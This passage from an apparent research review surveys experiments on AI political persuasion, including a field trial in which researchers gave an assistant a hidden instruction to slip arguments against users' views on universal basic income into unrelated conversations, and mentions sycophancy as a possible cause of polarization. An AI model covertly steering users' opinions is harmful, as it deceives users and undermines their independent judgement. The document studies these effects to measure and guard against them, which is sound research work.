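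Directly comparing people who had talked to the two chatbots gave a similar figure, 26% of the original gap, but with fewer participants and a smaller effect, it was not distinguishable from zero. In another unplanned analysis, the groups still differed by 3 percentage points in intention to vote for Harris but did not differ at all in intention to vote for Trump.

### Compared with what

David Rand, who co-authored the study, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than the effect of campaign ads. That comparison relied on other researchers' ad experiments, which had different participants. Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by showing some participants a 30-to-60-second video arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition, and having others discuss the same policy with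 an AI. Compared with a control group, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the AI raised it by 20.3.

So a short video produced two-thirds of the AI's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result with text. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by only 2.9 points more. If a voter who talks to an assistant would otherwise have read a leaflet or watched an ad for the same side, the assistant adds only 3 points, although the experiment measured 9 against a neutral group.

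### Agreeing with a petition and signing it

Participants can report an opinion on a scale without having to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations also change what people do. The researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults and assigned each one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and pig welfare. Most participants talked to a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim, and the rest discussed a neutral topic. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and submit the form.

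The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study (September 2025) and by 19.7 in the second (March 2026). In the first study, participants who had talked to the persuasive models also gave the organization 8 pence more of their bonus on average and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with it when they could switch to another charity.

The researchers then checked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first study had 15 conditions, each a combination of a model and a type of instruction, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. For each condition, they calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

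The correlations alone don't rule out a moderate link. They are based on only fifteen conditions and eight strategies, so by the usual approximation the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and the second with anything from −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on signing also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points across strategies, which left little variation for attitudes to predict.

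Other results in the paper support the same conclusion, however. In the second study, giving facts about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signing. Conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on attitudes (a correlation of about 0.85 in both studies) but not on signing. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already did.

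Some of the eight strategies had no detectable effect on attitudes, yet every one raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. An evaluator whose safety test measured only attitudes would have judged those strategies harmless. Such a test could also rank models in the wrong order, and changes in opinion can't be converted into signatures or votes at a fixed rate.

Suppose a neighbour of Ruth's already rates the library tax at 95 out of 100 but seldom votes in local elections. An assistant gets him to plan when he will go to the polling station, which resembles one of the more effective strategies in the second study, and he votes for the tax. The survey would record no influence because his rating is still 95.

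The 19.7-point effect is evidence that talking to an AI can change what people do, but it doesn't show how much it changes turnout three weeks later. Participants signed an online petition straight after the conversation, before anything else could distract them. Voting also takes more effort than signing a petition, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe the behaviours they measured as requiring relatively little effort.

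### Assistants without instructions to persuade

Ordinary assistants don't usually have instructions to persuade the user. The main experiment on their influence is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed a policy topic with the model as a discussion partner, and the rest talked about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals. Overall, about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The six models differed little in their effects, which were modest compared with those of models told to persuade.

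People who disagree about a policy won't agree on which direction of influence is good, so Hewitt and colleagues judge the process instead. Their standard is the *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in their average opinion suggests how the public's views would shift if people had time to consider the matter. If an assistant moves people in the same directions on the same proposals, Hewitt and colleagues treat that as a first reason to think its influence is benign.

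All 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Changes in opinion after talking to the models correlated positively with the changes in those polls, both for questions about US policy and for questions about how chatbots should behave. The travel group showed no correlation, so discussing the policy, rather than just using a chatbot, seems to have produced it.

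The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, but the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged. The overall spread of opinion widened slightly after the AI conversations, although the difference from the travel group could have been chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a model is more likely than a stranger from the other party to agree with a user, but their data can't confirm it. An evaluator should look at the spread as well as the average, because opposite shifts can cancel out. If half the users move from 3 to 2 and the other half from 7 to 8, the average stays at 5 and the assistant appears to have had no effect.

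Hewitt and colleagues themselves raise several objections to the standard. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and no selection is perfectly neutral. Polls also go out of date, and the team left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. An assistant might also inform people better than the deliberation did, and the benchmark would penalize it for that. For these reasons, they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

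A correlation also measures only the pattern of changes, not their size. An assistant that moved each opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, but three times as far, would score perfectly. An assistant that produced the same changes through one-sided argument might too, because the benchmark compares results, not how the conversation produced them. The benchmark is better suited to flagging cases for investigation, such as a model that moves opinion the opposite way on a question that affects its maker's profits, than to certifying that a model's influence is acceptable.

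A much smaller study suggests that a balanced assistant changes fewer minds than an argumentative one. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 31% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, and 59% did after talking to one that always disagreed with them. The study had 83 participants and no control group without a chatbot, so nobody knows how many of the 31% would have changed their opinion anyway.

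### Warnings of bias

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI model, some participants read a short notice explaining that developers or others can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced opinion change by about half (48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%). Telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference.

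The estimate that the warning halved opinion change is less certain than its interval suggests. When the researchers pooled the results in points rather than percentages, the warning reduced opinion change by 2.1 points, compared with an average change of 8.4 points without a warning. That is closer to a quarter, though the ratio is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The percentage may also be too low. The model nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time regardless. Some of the 8.4 points is probably this drift, which a warning can't prevent.

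A warning about party bias had a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of these beliefs. Participants who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party changed their views 28% less than participants who had read nothing. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more. Because the AI was arguing for the economists' consensus under instructions to stay truthful, the warning left more people with the misconception.

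These results also affect how to read the other experiments. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more resistant than Ruth, who has no reason to think her assistant is campaigning for the library tax. If politicians keep accusing chatbots of bias, as DiGiuseppe and Robison expect, an unchanged model could become less persuasive.

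### Paid attention

Random assignment makes these experiments strong evidence about what happens once a conversation takes place, but the researchers supply the conversation and usually the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants could have stopped after two turns for the same pay but averaged seven, which suggests that they were interested. However, they had come to the site to do paid tasks, with nothing else competing for their time. The researchers say that attention is perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, because it is unclear how many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion. They repeat in their 2026 paper that such engagement may be hard to achieve outside a paid survey. To estimate the influence on society, the effect of a conversation has to be multiplied by how often such conversations happen, which these experiments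 do not measure.

These experiments also leave out most competing messages. A participant hears one side from one chatbot and then rates the statement before her brother, a newspaper or a rival campaign can reply. Follow-up surveys capture some of this competition because participants have had a month of other messages by then, which may partly explain why so much of the effect has gone. People like Ruth's niece don't appear in the data, because the participants are strangers to one another and each reports only her own opinion. Someone who repeats the chatbot's figures to her whole family that evening therefore counts the same as someone who never mentions them.

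Velez and colleagues show how much the effect of AI persuasion can depend on the setting. An AI that argued openly in a single assigned conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while subtler persuasion by an assistant that people used for eight weeks had little effect.

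## Field experiments with assistants in ordinary use

Velez and colleagues built an assistant and gave it to 3,160 American voters in the summer of 2026 to test how far a slanted assistant would shift the opinions of people who use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some participants' assistants slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income (UBI). This moved their opinions about a tenth as far as a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly. The trial is the most direct evidence so far on political persuasion in everyday use, but it covered only one issue and was too small to detect very small effects.

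### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The assistant could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the participant switched to Claude Sonnet 5. Participants who already used another assistant transferred a summary of their preferences from it, so that the new one could use them from the start.

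For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do small tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. This gave people time to get used to it, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- In the *hidden-persuasion group* (1,422 people), the assistant had an extra instruction to argue against the participant's view of UBI. It watched for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty and added a sentence or two, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted.
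- The *control group* (1,106 people) had the same assistant without the instruction.
- The *open-persuasion group* (632 people) also had the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. Then, during the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of UBI.

Suppose Ruth opposed UBI and asked the first group's assistant about unemployment benefits. It would answer her question and might then add that a regular payment to everyone would spare people the paperwork.

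Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) as a topic on which persuasion had a good chance of working. Most Americans probably don't have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into many conversations about work and money. AI companies might also have a motive to promote it. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

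### A small effect that users partly noticed

At the end of the eight weeks, 2,566 participants answered three questions about UBI. The first column of results compares the hidden-persuasion group with everyone else, or with the control group alone for the two ratings. The second column compares the open-persuasion group with the control group after the survey chat, in which the control group discussed autumn.

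| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift on a yes/no item | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rated as trying to persuade | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| Rated as biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

The effect of hidden persuasion is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, and it is statistically significant only because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test. Seven weekly surveys during the trial, each with a single question about UBI, detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

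For the yes/no item, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against. The estimated effect is 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so on this measure hidden persuasion could have had no effect or could have moved nearly four votes in a hundred.

The effect on participants' suspicions was larger than the effect on their opinions. People in the hidden-persuasion group were also less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it (0.11 SD in each case), although they trusted it as much as others did and sent about as many messages. Participants rated the assistant's bias only in the final survey, so nobody knows when the suspicions began. A company that tried hidden persuasion would risk losing some customers for a very small shift in opinion.

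### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story in every participant's daily news digest and added suggestions for economic topics to the home page. Both changes applied to all three groups, so they didn't bias the comparison. By the end, the assistant had mentioned UBI to 60% of the hidden-persuasion group. Without the changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

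Even then, the assistant mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of the group's conversations. It could fit in arguments for UBI more easily than arguments against it, so opponents of UBI heard about it in more conversations than supporters did (an average of 3.0, compared with 1.8). The assistant would have had even fewer chances to raise most other political issues. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

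The researchers estimated the effect on people exposed to persuasion to see how much of the gap this rarity explains. A mention of UBI didn't always count as persuasion, because the assistant sometimes failed to argue its assigned side. Among people who took the final survey, being in the hidden-persuasion group raised by 51 percentage points the chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant did argue that side. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 SD on those exposed (using unrounded figures).

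If rarity were the whole explanation, the people reached would have moved by 0.36 SD, as far as the people in the open conversation. The effect of assignment would then have been 0.51 times 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, five times what the trial found. The estimate of 0.068 SD also assumes that only conversations arguing the assigned side had any effect. If weaker mentions moved people too, that estimate is too high and rarity explains even less.

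The messages were also much weaker. In a typical conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. The models were capable of stronger persuasion. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

Timing may also explain some of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but a participant might have read the assistant's remark about UBI weeks before the survey. Among people who had given the assistant an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those exposed to the remark was 0.14 SD. This is only suggestive, since people who discuss money on a given day may differ from those who don't.

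It does fit with how quickly other effects faded. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, only twice the effect of hidden persuasion on the people it reached. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, which could have tested this, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

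A pilot on the same platform followed people for longer. In July, before the UBI trial, the researchers paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media and mental health with an assistant that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided assistant moved opinion by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. As in the main trial, the one-sided assistant hid its purpose, but here it could argue at length because participants were paid to discuss the topic.

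### Replaying old conversations

Comparing people who heard many arguments about UBI with people who heard few would not reliably show whether more hidden persuasion would have worked better, because it would bring back selection bias. Someone who asks about layoffs and rent every week probably has different views on UBI from someone who asks about recipes, whatever the assistant tells them.

Velez and colleagues worked around this problem by replaying conversations from the first four weeks, before the hidden instruction existed. They reran the opening turns of each participant's old conversations through the model with the instruction added, and counted how often the new replies argued for the assigned side. No participant saw these replies. This count predicts how many chances each person would give the assistant to argue for that side, and the treatment can't have influenced it. The researchers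 could then compare people in the hidden-persuasion group with people in the other groups who were likely to give the assistant just as many chances.

Participants with more predicted openings had more persuasive conversations during the trial. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But hidden persuasion affected both groups about equally. An increase of one standard deviation in predicted openings changed the effect by −0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

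One explanation is that a brief aside in a conversation about something else has little effect, however often it appears. Another is that people who talk about the economy a lot have firmer opinions about it, which would offset the effect of seeing more asides.

The test was also too imprecise to detect a modest benefit from a higher dose. People in the group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 SD, or a little under 0.03 SD per conversation. If each further conversation added the same amount, the top third would have moved about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third. With around 840 people in each third, the smallest detectable difference is roughly 0.12 SD. The result therefore rules out each aside having as much effect as a full persuasive conversation, but it doesn't show that repetition has no effect.

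Replay was less accurate at predicting how often the assistant would bring up UBI. When the researchers tested the final instruction on 100 opening messages from the first four weeks, the model raised UBI in 23% of conversations when arguing against it and 30% when arguing for it. In live conversations, the rate was 3.4%. The early conversations included paid tasks such as researching economic data, which may partly explain the gap. An evaluator can use replay to predict which users are likely to see a kind of content without showing it to any of them, but should check the predicted rate against real conversations.

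### How small an effect the trial could find

The main estimate had a standard error of 0.018 SD, which is how far chance alone would typically move it. A true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected with the usual two-sided test, so the smallest detectable effect was about 0.05 SD. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a trial of this size would detect it only about half the time.

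To detect an effect of 0.01 SD, equivalent to 14 in every 1,000 people moving up one step on the UBI scale, an evaluator would need a standard error one-fifth as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the trial would need about 25 times as many people, or some 65,000 completing the final survey. At the response rate Velez and colleagues had, recruiting them would take more than 120 million emails.

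The researchers had already used the main statistical method for improving precision, which was to adjust for six earlier measurements of each participant's opinion of UBI. Without these measurements, they would have needed several times as many people for the same standard error. An evaluator who wants to rule out effects of 0.01 SD will need either a much cheaper way to recruit people or access to an assistant that people already use.

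### Limits in both directions

Some features of the trial probably made hidden persuasion look more effective than it would be in practice. Participants received $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, and the added news stories and suggestions steered them toward economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election, where people's views are firmer.

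Other features of the experiment may have led it to understate how much influence an assistant could have. The researchers kept the instruction restrained so that users wouldn't become suspicious. A company that cared less about being caught could have the assistant argue at greater length, train the model to be persuasive, or feed it slanted sources, and could continue for years. The consent form also told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, and a similar short notice noticeably weakened persuasion in the warning experiments described earlier. The sample was also more Democratic than the electorate (51% compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states) and voted more regularly.

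Everyone in the trial had the assistant, so the comparison shows what the hidden instruction added but not how an ordinary assistant affects its users. If the unmodified models already leaned toward UBI, people in all three groups would have been exposed to that lean, and comparing the groups would not have revealed its effect.

The trial also doesn't measure any effect on participants' friends or families, because the surveys asked participants only for their own views. The questions in the appendix mention friends or family only twice, in an item about recommending the platform to a friend and in one about whether social media keeps people connected, and neither item covers what friends or relatives think. Participants were scattered across three states and few can have known each other, so conversations between the groups probably didn't distort the estimate.

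### BallotBot and real votes

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied measures that, unlike UBI, were on the ballot. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each one to a proposition on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half of the participants could question BallotBot, a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini that answered only from the state's official voter guide. The other half had the guide itself, which is a more realistic comparison than no information at all.

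In a quiz on their proposition, BallotBot users got 89% of the harder questions right, compared with 76% for people using the guide. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, everyone took a similar quiz without help, and both groups got about 66% right.

Participants could keep using their chatbot or guide during that week, but only about one in seven did, even though an election was approaching and they had received an email reminder. This is useful evidence of how much people will use a political assistant when nobody is paying them for right answers.

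After the election, Ash and colleagues asked people how they had voted. BallotBot users were 1 percentage point more likely to say they had voted yes on the minimum wage, and about 9 points more likely on both rent control and criminal penalties. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, because the standard errors range from 5.6 to 6.8 points. By the same rule as before, the smallest detectable effects were between 16 and 19 points.

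Those are very large effects for a chatbot that summarizes a voter guide. By the vote count in the paper, the minimum-wage proposition lost by 51% to 49%, and a shift of about 1.3 points would have reversed the result. The BallotBot trial had 262 voters across its two groups, but a trial with no adjustment for earlier opinions would need more than 20,000 in each group to detect a shift that small for that proposition alone.

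The sample was so small partly because recruitment fell short. Ash and colleagues planned for 2,400 people in the trial's public registration. They left the minimum detectable effect blank there, and their pre-trial analysis plan has no power calculation. Of the 1,463 people who took part, 913 answered the survey after the election, and dividing them among three propositions left between 218 and 262 voters for each. Ash and colleagues call the estimates for votes "somewhat imprecise" but conclude that BallotBot did not change voting decisions. The data don't support such a firm claim, because they are compatible with no effect and also with one large enough to decide most close elections.

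### Weeks of daily conversation

Several other trials have followed people through repeated conversations with an AI, mostly about their personal lives. In the largest, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants received $100 for completing the study. The original report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), covers outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

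In a later analysis, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that the share of participants who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the four weeks. The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). On its own, this is only a before-and-after comparison, so other events during the month could have contributed to the changes.

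The comparison between topics is stronger because topics were randomly assigned. Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those who discussed impersonal ones. So the topic seems to affect this preference more than daily ChatGPT use alone does.

The groups in this comparison already differed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal-topic group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal-topic group. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between groups of around 330 people. A likely cause is that Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after excluding those who skipped surveys or daily tasks. If daily conversations about their private lives put off people who disliked talking to an AI, those who stayed in that group would have been unusually fond of it.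 The analysis adjusts for people's first answers, but that may not remove the whole difference.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether personalization makes repeated conversations more influential. For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a model for advice about relationships. One version of the model remembered nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. Participants felt closer to the model and found it more useful each day, but at about the same rate with all three versions.

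Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But they randomized only which version people used and had no comparison group without AI, so answering the same survey every day might have changed people's answers by itself. They also designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 SD, almost nine times the effect of hidden persuasion on opinions of UBI, so they could have missed effects of personalization as small as the UBI effect.

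On the first day, people using the version with memory were 0.35 SD less inclined to follow its advice, although it had nothing to remember yet. The only difference at that point was an instruction to personalize in its prompt. A trial of a new feature can therefore end up testing the wording of the prompt that comes with it.

People may also come to rely on an AI's judgement without improving their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), AI helped participants assess misinformation in sessions spread over a month. Agreement with the AI made up 23.0% of their side of the conversations at the start and 28.5% at the end, while independent thinking stayed at around 7%. BallotBot's users likewise did better only while they had access to the chatbot.

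### Adding AI to a real product, and taking it away

To learn what difference an assistant itself makes, researchers have to compare people who have one with people who don't. The Washington Post did this before it launched AI answers in its search engine. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. It covered 37,561 readers over 38 days around the 2024 presidential election. All of them saw the usual list of articles when they searched the site, and a randomly chosen 10,922 also saw an AI answer above it. Nobody paid the readers or told them what to search for.

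Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often, and 55% of them encountered at least one of the most widely read topics, compared with 37% of readers without AI answers. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that AI search gives readers more information in common. But this measure includes any answer that appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. When only articles that readers opened are counted, the share was 35% with AI answers and 37% without them. The experiment shows that a publisher can run a large randomized trial inside a working product, but it didn't ask readers what they believed, so it doesn't show whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

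A trial that offers people an assistant tells us little about its effect on people who already use one, and measuring that effect requires taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and used software to block more than thirty of these assistants. Half of the participants stopped for two weeks. The others stopped for one day, so that they too would feel they were taking part in an experiment about giving up AI.

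The people who went two weeks without AI became 0.10 SD less lonely than the others and had 0.18 SD more in-person contact. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than for company. They were still less lonely two weeks after the trial, though about three in ten participants didn't answer the follow-up survey.

The loneliness result is fragile. A trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 SD or more, and when a small trial finds a significant effect, its estimate tends to be too large. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out anyone who needs it for a job or values it more than that. They measured loneliness, well-being and social contact, so their results don't show how assistants affect political opinions. Researchers could study that with the same design by blocking assistants in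 the weeks before a vote and asking people about the ballot measures.

Participants' own accounts suggest that an assistant can influence people without persuading them of anything, by taking the place of conversations with other people. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of those who had gone without AI for two weeks mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Without her assistant, Ruth might have asked her brother what the library tax would cost, and he could have argued against the tax before she made up her mind.

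## Private sharing and effects passed from person to person

The trials of assistants described so far surveyed only their own participants. If Ruth had taken part in one, the researchers would have recorded her view of the library tax but missed her niece's vote. Researchers can see very little of the private messages and conversations that link one person's views to another's. They can still measure the effect if access to the assistant is random and they survey the people around its users. Political scientists have used this approach to study voter turnout. Their estimates suggest that roughly 30% to 60% of an effect on one person carries over to someone they live with or are close to, but several estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero.

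### What researchers can see of private sharing

When someone clicks a link on a web page, the browser usually sends the new site information about where the click came from. Links in emails and instant messages often carry no such information, so analytics programs count those visits as "direct", as if the reader had typed in the address. In 2012 Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic named this hidden traffic *dark social*. His article, which also ran in Quartz as *We have the history of the social web wrong*, used a calculation by the analytics firm Chartbeat. Chartbeat took all visits with no recorded source and excluded those to home pages and section pages, which people might have typed or bookmarked. The rest went to articles with long addresses that nobody types, so Chartbeat assumed that those readers had followed a link from someone. Across its media sites, these visits made up almost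 69% of the traffic from social sources, compared with 20% from Facebook and 6% from Twitter.

To check how often the source goes missing, a researcher has to know beforehand where each visit comes from. For *Dark Social Falsely Attributes Significant Percentages of Web Traffic as Direct* (2023), the marketing company SparkToro set up 16 web pages, shared each address through only one channel, and asked about 100 people to click. Google Analytics lost the source of every visit from WhatsApp, Slack and Discord, and of 75% of visits from Facebook Messenger. It also lost the source of every visit from TikTok and Mastodon, where people mostly post in public, so a missing source doesn't prove that somebody shared the link privately. Both methods count only links, so they would miss Ruth's case, in which she didn't send one.

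Other researchers have tried to read the messages themselves, mostly on WhatsApp. The easiest to collect are in public groups, which anyone with an invitation link can join. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) used software to join such groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and save everything posted from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after it. A 2018 survey cited in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) found that more than one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to a public political group.

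Public WhatsApp groups are a poor guide to what families say to each other, however. In *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, Daniels, writing as a vice-president of WhatsApp, said that over 90% of messages in Brazil were one-to-one and that most groups had about six people. Those figures are several years old, but Ruth's family chat is still much more like a group of six than a party's recruiting channel. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) used the largest sample of WhatsApp data then available, all from public groups, and acknowledges that the sample is not representative.

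Some of the private messages can be collected through tip lines, which are phone numbers where people forward messages they want fact-checked. During India's 2019 election, a tip line called Checkpoint received 88,662 text messages and 48,978 images. Over the same period, researchers monitoring more than 5,000 public groups collected about 669,000 texts and 1.3 million images. The tip line's collection is smaller, but it can include messages from chats that no researcher could join. However, people send in only what they doubt or are curious about, so Ruth's relatives had no reason to ask a fact-checker about a plausible figure like $40.

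In data donation, people agree to give researchers copies of some of their chats. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) presents a tool for doing this on a large scale, and ways to choose a sample and follow the law and research ethics. Donations can include the small private groups that the other methods miss. But people who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse, and every chat also contains messages from people who weren't asked. A donated chat would show that Ruth wrote "$40", but not where she got the figure or what her niece did after reading it.

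Researchers could use a survey to ask people whether they have repeated something a chatbot told them, either in spoken conversation or in messages. Ruth could probably answer that for a recent conversation, but her niece couldn't, because she doesn't know a chatbot was involved. People also bring claims to chatbots. Most of the people in Pew's midterm survey who used chatbots for election information wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere. A claim can therefore go from a relative to a chatbot and back to the family chat, and even a complete record of the messages might not show who influenced whom.

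An assistant's answers are harder to trace through private chats than news links or viral images. Researchers can search thousands of chats for copies of the same picture, but an assistant writes a different answer for each user, and people often pass on only the gist.

### What sharing does to a trial

A simple model shows what goes wrong when a trial ignores sharing. Suppose that having the assistant shifts a person's own opinion by *d*. If all her contacts have it too, what they tell her shifts her opinion by a further *s*, and if only some of them have it, she gets that share of *s*:

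shift in opinion = *d* (if she has the assistant) + *s* × the share of her contacts who have it

Let *d* be 0.034 SD, the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion in the universal basic income (UBI) trial by Velez and colleagues. Let *s* be 0.020 SD, an invented figure.

Suppose researchers give the assistant to a random half of a large population. If treated and untreated people are thoroughly mixed, about half of everyone's contacts have the assistant. People with the assistant shift by 0.034 plus half of 0.020, or 0.044, and people without it shift by half of 0.020, or 0.010. The difference is 0.034, which is *d* alone.

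If everyone had the assistant, the average shift would be *d* + *s*, or 0.054, which is the total effect. The trial has missed more than a third of it. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of *d* more precise.

The estimate can even fall below *d* if people in the control group receive the content itself. Suppose users paste the assistant's paragraphs into group chats, and a fifth of the control group reads one and shifts by the full 0.034. Suppose also that people who already have the assistant learn nothing new from the pasted text. The control group then shifts by 0.007 on average, and the measured difference is only 0.027. This happened in the library-tax example, where messages from a sister persuaded two people in the comparison group. In the advertising studies, Facebook could at least look for such cases, because people shared the ads on its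 own platform.

### Randomizing whole communities

To capture more of the spillover, researchers can randomly assign the assistant to whole communities, such as towns, schools or workplaces, instead of to individuals. Suppose that 80% of each person's contacts are in their own community and that a random half of the communities get the assistant. In a treated community, 90% of a person's contacts have it, made up of the 80% inside the community and half of the 20% outside. Members shift by 0.034 + 0.9 × 0.020, or 0.052. In an untreated community, 10% of a person's contacts have the assistant, and members shift by 0.002. The difference is 0.050, which is most of the true effect of 0.054.

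This design gives a single number that combines the effects of people's own use of the assistant and of what they heard from others. A *two-stage design* separates the two effects. Researchers randomly choose what share of each community will get the assistant, then randomly choose which members will get it. The table applies the same model to a trial with a third of the communities assigned to each of three shares.

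| Share of the community with the assistant | Share of a member's contacts with it | Shift among members without it | Shift among members with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 0.0016 | – |
| 40% | 40% | 0.0080 | 0.0420 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.0144 | 0.0484 |

Within a community, members with the assistant shift by 0.034 more than members without it, so *d* is 0.034. To find *s*, the researchers compare people without the assistant across communities. Those in the bottom row shift by 0.0128 more than those in the top row, and the share of their contacts who have the assistant is 64 percentage points higher, so *s* is 0.0128 divided by 0.64, or 0.020.

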